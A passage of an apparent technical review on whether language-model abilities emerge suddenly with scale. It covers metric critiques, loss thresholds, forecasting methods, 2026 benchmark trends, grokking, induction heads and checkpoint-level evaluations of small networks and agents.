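| Beating guesswork on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often repeat falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
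| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google model, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower such thresholds. Failure at every size tested is also weak evidence that larger models will fail too. When GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test at every size, its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and three times as many parameters.

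Ganguli and colleagues compare these jumps with the average loss, which follows a simple curve over several orders of magnitude of model size, data and computing power. Their examples vary in strength. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. These sizes are too far apart to show where the rise began or how steep it was. A Google model that writes programs solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion. Its success rate roughly doubled when its size doubled, which looks abrupt mainly because the smaller versions had improved so little.

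### How exact matching bends a smooth curve

Schaeffer and colleagues showed how a smooth improvement could produce such graphs. Suppose the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, where c and α are constants and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of credit is p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

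| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As a model improves, its average number of wrong tokens per answer falls gradually, from four to two, then one, then almost none, while its share of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises steeply. The effect grows with the length of the answer. At 0.90 accuracy per token, a model gets 59% of five-token answers right but only 0.5% of fifty-token answers.

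Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent, which matters when using the formula. If answers are 20 tokens long, an average of one wrong token in 20 could mean that no answers are perfect, because each contains one mistake, or that 95% are perfect, because the other 5% are wrong in every token.

In three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The negative logarithm of the success rate falls from 2.53 to 0.22 between them, so a power law in parameter count fitted to these two scores has an exponent of about −0.93. The same curve predicts a success rate of 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, where the reported figure was under 1%. One smooth curve therefore fits all the reported scores, but a curve with two adjustable constants should fit two scores and an upper limit fairly easily.

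Despite the fit, the ability can't be predicted from the average loss. Michaud's group found that the overall loss of the Pythia models fell as a power of model size with an exponent of only 0.083, so the loss on addition must have fallen far faster than the loss on ordinary text. A forecaster would have needed the small models' success rates on addition, which were too low for an ordinary test to measure.

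### The re-scored tasks

Wei and colleagues had raised part of this objection. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they pointed out that this improvement could not be used to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, replacing exact matching with *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. Under the new score, the same answers showed smooth improvement instead of jumps. When they kept exact matching but tested the models on many more problems, every model did better than chance.

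Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified in it occurred under two metrics, exact matching and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives full credit if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option and none otherwise. The 92% figure would be more convincing alongside the share of all tasks that use those two metrics, because a popular metric will account for many of the jumps whatever their cause.

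They add that a search this wide will find some jumps by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at around a million. Those figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for some jumps to appear by chance.

The explanation for the 20-token example doesn't fit the multiple-choice results, where each answer is a single choice. A tiny change in probabilities can flip one question's score from 0 to 1, but the average over hundreds of questions jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size. Wei and colleagues had already argued that the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since many of their examples were classification tasks.

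For these tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Lower is better. With this score, the jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown under multiple-choice grading disappeared.

The researchers also produced jumps on purpose, using image networks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities there. In one experiment, small networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The same thing happened in another experiment, where networks labelled handwritten characters and got credit only if they labelled several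 in a row correctly.

These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it caused any particular published jump. The paper acknowledges this and allows that some abilities may genuinely appear abruptly. Schaeffer was less cautious in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

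### A threshold that survives the change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had about the same score regardless of size, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one.

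On eight of the sets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, a typical probability of 11% for the correct token, and then started to climb. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the maths word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The shared threshold is striking, but less so than it would be across four unrelated tests, because these are two kinds of test in two languages.

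For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with smoother scores. The probability that the model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved before that, but they explain why this need not mean that the model knew more. With four options, a model that puts 25% on each scores 0.75. A model that guesses at random, putting 70% on one option and 10% on each of the others, scores 1.02 on average. If it learns only to be less confident, its score can improve to 0.75 without any more correct answers. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could have happened this way.

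Scores rise gradually once the loss has passed the threshold, so the threshold is a bend in the curve, not a jump. A loss value is meaningful only for one body of text and one tokenizer. Du and colleagues warn that their result doesn't guarantee further thresholds at larger scales.

### Two groups of runs

Random variation between runs provides a different answer to the metric critique. Zhao and colleagues found that their re-scrambled language models fell into two groups on a multiple-choice exam, and they found the same split in small networks trained from scratch. These networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit problems. At many network sizes, some of the 200 seeds produced networks that succeeded on the longer numbers, while others produced networks that failed.

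To check that exact matching had not caused the split, Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes smoothly as the model does. The two groups remained. On the exam, the loss on the correct answers also fell into groups, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). The training loss of the same 80 runs formed one smooth cluster, so models with similar overall loss had very different abilities, contrary to what Du's group found. The findings may differ because Zhao and colleagues used a small model and too little exam data to teach it the answer format reliably.

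A smooth average can therefore mean that the chance of a jump is rising with model size. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful ones 80%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many seeds climbs evenly from 8% to 72%. A developer who trains one model at each size will usually see scores of 0% and then 80%, and the size at which the score changes will depend on chance. A larger model may even score 0% after a smaller one has scored 80%.

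The addition experiment also had a real threshold. No network below a minimum capacity could add the longer numbers, and above it some suddenly could. A graph with one run per size would probably put the threshold at the size where most runs succeeded, which was well above this minimum.

Zhao and colleagues got a similar result for grammar. They trained networks on sentences that fitted two rules for turning a statement into a question, then tested them on sentences where the rules gave different answers. With six layers, most seeds always followed the correct English rule, while some always followed the wrong one. With three layers, nearly all scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently.

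All these models are small, and nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times. The split on the exam was also mostly about following the answer format, a narrower skill than knowing the answers. The experiments show that a jump can be real even though the probability behind it changes smoothly, but not how many of the published jumps are like this.

### When the whole answer has to be right

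Exact matching is the right score for tasks where one error ruins the result, even if its graph is misleading about how the model improved. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The same applies to some dangerous abilities, because an attack that fails at the last step does no harm. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

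A smooth score is a better basis for a forecast than an exact-match score because it changes while the exact-match score is still zero. But it does not measure what the user will experience, and the formula for converting it into an exact-match score assumes that mistakes are independent. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the success rate on whole answers while it is still very low, which takes far more attempts than a normal test.

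### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model keep trying each question until it had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate as the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

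If the formula for exact matching holds, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line, which can be extended to make a forecast. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Their best-known method fits a separate curve to each question. The table shows the results for two series of models, which they trained on different data.

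| Task | Actual success rate | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (first series) | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs (second series) | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's headline figure, the 0.05% error, is the best of the four. Fitting a single curve to each whole test gave larger errors on the first three rows, at 9% to 21%, but a smaller error on the films, at 9%. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for the fit, and it took about 2.6 times as much computing power to train because larger models also trained on more text. It was still weak at every task, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method could predict a rise to 80%.

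Hu and colleagues found that on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples, improvement sped up as the models grew instead of following the straight line. A straight-line forecast would have been too low for the larger models. The other three tasks had too few measurable scores to tell. They also prove that if a task consists of several steps and each step follows the formula, progress should slow down, so a chain of such steps cannot explain the acceleration. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one eventually taking over, but they have only checked that a curve based on this idea fits the scores.

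This method needs tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple choice. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to cover such tasks. They fine-tuned weak models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task, and the models started to beat guesswork earlier than they would have without this help. More examples moved the starting point further. The forecast takes four steps:

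1. Take saved checkpoints of a small model that can't yet do the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint several times, with different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the training loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these starting points and extend it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

The fitted curve is E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C, where E is the loss at the starting point, D is the number of examples, and k, a and C are constants. Snell and colleagues fitted it only to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints from the OpenLLaMA series and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. That can be a large margin, since for the larger LLaMA 2 models they equate a fall of 0.15 with growing from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion.

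Snell and colleagues tested how far ahead the method could forecast by removing the best checkpoints until the forecasts failed. They could predict the start of improvement on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 for a test of common sense. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed, so the figure of 3.9 is less secure. Snell and colleagues compare these results with OpenAI's claim to have predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Those scores mostly measured abilities that smaller models already had, which are much easier to forecast.

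Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check because nobody built the larger model it was about. The LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, and the method predicted that a larger version trained on the same data would start to improve at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The four successful forecasts were all on tasks where larger models were already known to improve, so they don't show how often the method would predict an improvement that doesn't happen.

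### The index and the benchmarks in 2026

Recent results show the same contrast between a steady average and a single test. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability index. Its September 2026 analysis found that the best score on the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest model 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier, which is close to that rate.

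ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026, revised April) reports a best AI score of 0.5%. The foundation's later posts report 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. At 14 points a year, Epoch's index would have risen only about 7 points over the same period.

How sudden the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores looks depends on the scale. In log-odds, the best score rose by about 4.5 between March and late July and by another 1.4 by early September. That is roughly one unit a month in both periods, with no jump. But three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have calculated the slope in March, when there was only one score.

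Comparisons over time are also misleading when the test conditions change. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, the foundation reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with a different harness that uses OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. A graph from the March score to the 99.9% would make the change of harness look like progress by the model.

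A benchmark's questions can also change between measurements. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The first score was on 50 problems and the second on 43, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set in between. Running the 2025 models on the corrected problems would show how much of the rise came from the correction.

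## Controlled experiments on small networks

A benchmark score measures a model's behaviour, so a jump in the score does not show what changed inside the model. Researchers can find out by studying networks small enough to analyse internally, especially on tasks where they already know every correct answer. In several such experiments, some quantity inside the network changed while the score stayed flat.

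### Parity, where partial knowledge earns nothing

In a *sparse parity* task, the input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of k particular bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn which k bits matter. Michaud's group built its subtasks this way, with k = 3 and n = 100, which gives 161,700 possible sets of three bits. A network that has identified only two of the three still does no better than guessing, because the answer also depends on the third bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

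*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that many kinds of network can learn sparse parity tasks, and that their training curves change abruptly when they do. In these tasks, the answer is the parity of k hidden bits out of n. On small versions, the number of steps before the change grows roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that rises with k. One possible explanation is that training searches at random until it finds the right bits, which would take about as long.

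Their theoretical analysis supports a different explanation. The gradient, which determines how training changes each parameter, is slightly different for the weights of the relevant bits than for the others. These small differences add up over many steps and steadily strengthen the right solution, although neither the loss nor the error rate shows it.

The two explanations have different consequences for forecasting. If training wandered at random, a network halfway to the sudden improvement would be no closer to the answer than at the start, and no measurement could give a warning. If the relevant weights strengthened steadily, a forecaster could look for a few input bits whose weights were growing faster than the others, but would need to know that the solution uses only a few bits.

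### Grokking: a circuit that forms before the jump

In *grokking*, a network gets every training example right early on but fails on examples it has not seen. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen examples rises sharply. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used for language models. The task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), then rose to nearly 100%. The same happened with all five random seeds.

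They then worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle, adds two numbers by adding their angles, and gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

In the main network, k took the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the researchers call key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, so with frequency 14 alone the correct answer would score 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 would score 0.998. With all five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

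To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one key frequency made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. They turned these tests into two measures for earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on them.

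| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building a general method for addition while its test score stayed flat. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, the memorised answers acted as noise that masked the general method. Nanda and colleagues trained with *weight decay*, which shrinks all the parameters a little at every step. The general method solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised answers. With less weight decay, the test score jumped much later, and with no weight decay or similar pressure,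 it never jumped. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss dropped sharply together.

This explanation has also led to predictions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this they predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising after further training on less data.

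The researchers could not have used the two loss measures as a warning during the original run, because calculating them requires the key frequencies, which they took from the finished network. A network that never generalises has no such frequencies, so there is no obvious way to calculate a false-alarm rate either. Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that do not depend on the final frequencies. The concentration of the network's weights on a few frequencies rose sharply only during cleanup. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly throughout circuit formation, but it does not show what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

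The measures also do not carry over easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tracks grokking with different measures for modular addition and modular multiplication. The network seemed to use all frequencies for multiplication, which made its method look hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, or 5. When the researcher analysed the network using these exponents, a few frequencies stood out again.

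*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, modular addition. A measure based on the circuit from one run might therefore fail to detect a different circuit learned in another run.

### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

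In the best-known internal change in language models, the model learns a simple form of copying. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C, because C followed B earlier. This skill depends on *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that read information from earlier tokens. One head records at each position which token came just before it. Another, the *induction head*, finds an earlier position whose recorded token matches the current token, and the model predicts the token at that position.

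Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed induction heads through training. At early checkpoints, the models relied on how common each token was and gained nothing from having seen the sequence before. The heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

A more specific score changed abruptly. Olsson's group calculated it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th, so losses of 2.8 and 2.4 would give a score of −0.4. Both losses depend on the model's general ability, but the difference measures how much the model gains from a longer passage.

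The timing alone would not prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson's group changed the design of the network. They built the first head's contribution directly into the attention calculation, so the circuit needed only one layer instead of two. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. This is stronger evidence than removing the heads from a finished model, because it shows that making the circuit easier to form also changes when the ability appears.

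However, the score can change sharply even if each head changes only gradually. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect caused the abrupt change.

### Splitting the loss into directions

Olsson's group had to decide which ability to measure, whereas *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* presents POLCA, a method for finding jumps without naming a skill first. It splits the loss by example and by *direction*, meaning a particular combination of parameter changes. If movement in one direction lowers the loss on an example by 0.3 while movement in another raises it by 0.3, the example's loss curve stays flat even though two things have changed.

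The method has three stages:

1. At many checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. Discard those along which the average loss does not fall over the whole run.
2. For each example and direction, estimate how much of the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints came from movement in that direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, with a correction for curvature.
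3. Add up these changes over time to get a curve, then group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers first tested POLCA on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew that two things should matter for each output digit: its position, and whether working it out required carrying a 1 from the column to its right. They compared POLCA with simpler ways of grouping the digits.

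| Curves used for grouping | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a late "breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to each single parameter | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions well but did not isolate carrying. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the best of all POLCA's groups. POLCA sorts the examples separately for each direction, so it has many chances to find a pure group. But in one of the top two directions, 90% of the examples in one group were carries, so the result does not depend on a single lucky group.

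For the last column, the researchers date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's rate of change increases most, and call it hidden if the average date falls after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. Even a gradual curve has a point where its rate of change increases most, so the 36% shows that POLCA finds late changes that the overall loss does not reveal. It does not show how abrupt those changes were.

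To study ordinary language, the researchers trained a network with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Nobody knows the true list of skills for English, and the researchers chose the final descriptions after looking at typical examples. Comparing these groups with random ones would show how meaningful the descriptions are.

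POLCA is useful for finding skills that nobody thought to test, but it works by looking back over a run, since it groups whole curves and takes some of its directions from late checkpoints. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps. They say that measuring this often, or even finding the directions, may take too much compute for large models.

### A measure of complexity

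Researchers can also measure how complex a network's current solution is without knowing what the solution does. The *local learning coefficient*, usually written λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. Some nearby parameter settings have a loss within a small tolerance of the original. Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of about 2^λ. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work equally well, which is typical of a simple solution.

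Barez and colleagues report that Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of transformers and found that it changed when known events occurred, including the formation of specialised attention heads. George Wang and colleagues later calculated it separately for each head in a two-layer transformer. Heads of the same type had similar curves, and the analysis led to the discovery of a previously undescribed circuit for common groups of tokens that are not necessarily adjacent. These estimates require a lot of computation, and researchers have made them for individual heads only in toy models.

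Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents that learn from reward. Their measure of performance is *regret*, the best possible average reward minus the reward the agent gets. They consider an idealised learner that keeps weighing all possible policies (ways of choosing actions) against the evidence so far. After n episodes, it prefers the policy with the lowest value of

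n × regret + λ × ln n

The regret term grows much faster than the complexity term, so the learner starts with simple policies and later switches to complex ones that perform better. The switch is sudden even though the evidence changes gradually. Suppose a complex policy has a complexity coefficient 100 higher than a simple one but a regret 0.1 lower. Ignoring the formula's smaller terms, the learner switches after about 9,100 episodes. With 1% more episodes, it favours the complex policy by more than 3,000 to one.

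Real training adjusts one network through small updates, and Elliott and colleagues say that its exact relationship to this idealised learner is still an open problem. They therefore tested the theory's qualitative prediction, that regret should fall in steps while the coefficient rises, on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. They estimated the coefficient in 25 runs with different seeds.

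| Phase | What the mouse does | Regret | Mean coefficient (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | High plateau | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | Lower plateau | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | Close to zero | 329 (85) |

The coefficient rose sharply at each change of policy, at the same time as regret dropped, so it gave no early warning. In this task the regret curve already showed the changes. The coefficient may be useful in tasks where many changes overlap and the average hides them.

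The coefficient also drifted downwards in every run during the last phase, although the mouse's policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network settling on a simpler representation of the same policy. A rule that flagged any change in the coefficient would therefore produce false alarms, but one that flagged only rapid rises might avoid them.

For the 25 runs, the researchers chose the settings that most often produced both changes of policy. With a higher share of random cheese positions, or a reward that depended less on speed, some runs went straight from the first phase to the third. As in hide-and-seek, the sequence of strategies depended on the details of training. If training had stopped at checkpoint 2,000 in the run they show in detail, the mouse would have headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

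### A language model goes from failure to mastery

Sudden learning after a long plateau also occurs in reinforcement learning with much larger networks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on puzzles based on the 2010 video game Manufactoria. The model had to write a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, for example by accepting only robots whose tape contains a certain pattern. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language for the task, so the model could not have seen it in its training text.

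Before this training, the model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. Its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%, though not necessarily zero.

The researchers first rewarded the model only when its program passed every test. They trained it with GRPO, which only compares answers with one another and so got no signal when every answer failed. They then rewarded the share of tests passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the model wrote almost no fully correct programs.

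Warming up with partial credit and then switching to the strict reward worked. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

A success rate "below 1%" could still have been growing steadily. If the odds of success had grown at a constant rate from 0.01% to 1% over those 450 steps, they would have needed about 900 more to reach 99%. A much faster rise would mean that growth had sped up, perhaps because solving one puzzle helped with the others.

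Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it differs from the modular addition case. Nanda's network had already mastered its training examples when the jump came, whereas this model was failing on its training puzzles too. Sun and colleagues also tracked scores without examining what changed inside the network.

Storing successful programs and reusing them in later training made the leap come earlier. Adding information about failed tests made it come earlier still, but training became less stable. Practising first on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practising on equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as numbers did not.

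Partial credit did not reliably predict full solutions. On a harder family of puzzles, it also rose modestly and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over large mixed benchmarks hides the small set of problems on which these leaps happen, and they recommend tracking those problems separately.

### From small networks to large ones

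These experiments are strong because the researchers could check their explanations by removing a frequency, redesigning a layer or calculating the best possible policy exactly. It is less clear how far the results apply to large models. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the same examples, and say that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over.

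Some evidence from language models supports the general pattern that an internal change comes before a visible one. Chen and colleagues, as described by Barez and colleagues, found that attention heads began to follow grammatical structure before scores on a grammar test improved, and that suppressing this structure delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the models' factual knowledge improved quickly.

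Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess and other games, learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and rediscovered human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. These ranges don't establish whether there were earlier signs that this knowledge would appear.

Nearly all the evidence for internal warnings is retrospective, according to Barez and colleagues. Researchers study the finished mechanism, design a measure from it, and apply that measure to saved checkpoints. A measure that works at one checkpoint may also fail at another. Some induction heads later take on a different role, and the parts of a network that carry out a method can change while the method survives. A monitor that follows one attention head could therefore lose its signal even though the ability it was tracking remains.

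## Behavioural tests run at every checkpoint

Behavioural tests, unlike most of the internal measures, don't require researchers to know how a network solves its task. An evaluator writes a fixed set of tests, each aimed at one ability, runs them all on every checkpoint, and keeps the scores separate rather than averaging them. If an agent learns to climb a ramp between two checkpoints, its score on a ramp test should change while the other scores stay about the same.

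### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

OpenAI built a suite of this kind for its hide-and-seek agents, using the same objects and controls as the game. The researchers gave each trained agent a new final layer and trained it on each task. They compared its progress with that of agents starting from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. In the counting test, they trained only the new layer.

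They also gave the tests to agents from each of the six stages of strategy.

| Test | Task | Results from stage one to stage six |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Say how many of six boxes went behind a wall on each side | Very good at stage one, worse later |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Better at every stage, 20% better by the last |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Improved |
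| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Little relation to stage |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter round a cylinder | Little relation to stage |

Agents trained on the full game did slightly better than both comparison groups on the two locking tests and the blueprint test, and slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* calls the differences "not drastic". On shelter construction, the full-game agents learned a little more slowly than agents that had started from scratch and ended level with them, despite having built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of what they had learned to be easy to reuse.

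These tests would not have revealed the biggest change in the agents' behaviour. On the two building tests, agents from stage one, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. One reason may be that the tests measured how well an agent learned a new task, not what it already did. A more direct test would put an agent, with no further training, in a fixed situation, such as a seeker next to a ramp and a closed shelter, and count how often it climbed in. OpenAI also picked the six agents by the strategies it had already seen, so the tests could not have independently shown when those strategies emerged.

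### Tasks kept out of training

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated 3D world that generates large numbers of games. An agent earns reward at every moment when its goal is true, for example while it holds a purple sphere near a yellow one. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) kept a set of tasks out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The finished agent earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve, which is a modest standard because meeting the goal for a single moment is enough.

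Stooke and colleagues adjusted each score for how much reward the task offered and tracked percentiles across tasks instead of relying on an average. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on 92 of 100 tasks and zero on the other eight, then learns to score 0.2 on four of the eight. The mean rises only from 0.736 to 0.744 and the median does not move, but the fifth percentile goes from 0 to 0.2. Low percentiles show when an agent starts scoring on tasks it used to fail completely, although an evaluator still has to look up which ones.

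Each new generation of agents changed the scale of the adjusted scores as performance improved during training. Comparing checkpoints from different generations would therefore require rescoring them all on one scale, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 ratings.

### Chess concepts and openings in AlphaZero

DeepMind recorded AlphaZero's training in much more detail, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a million-step run that started from random play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested when the network's internal activity began to reflect concepts that human players use.

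The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and used formulas to calculate concepts such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116. At each checkpoint they tested, they trained a *probe* for each concept on each of the network's 20 layers. A probe is a simple linear formula that estimates the concept from the layer's activity. It scores 1 if its estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Because the positions never changed, a rise in the score had to come from a change in the network.

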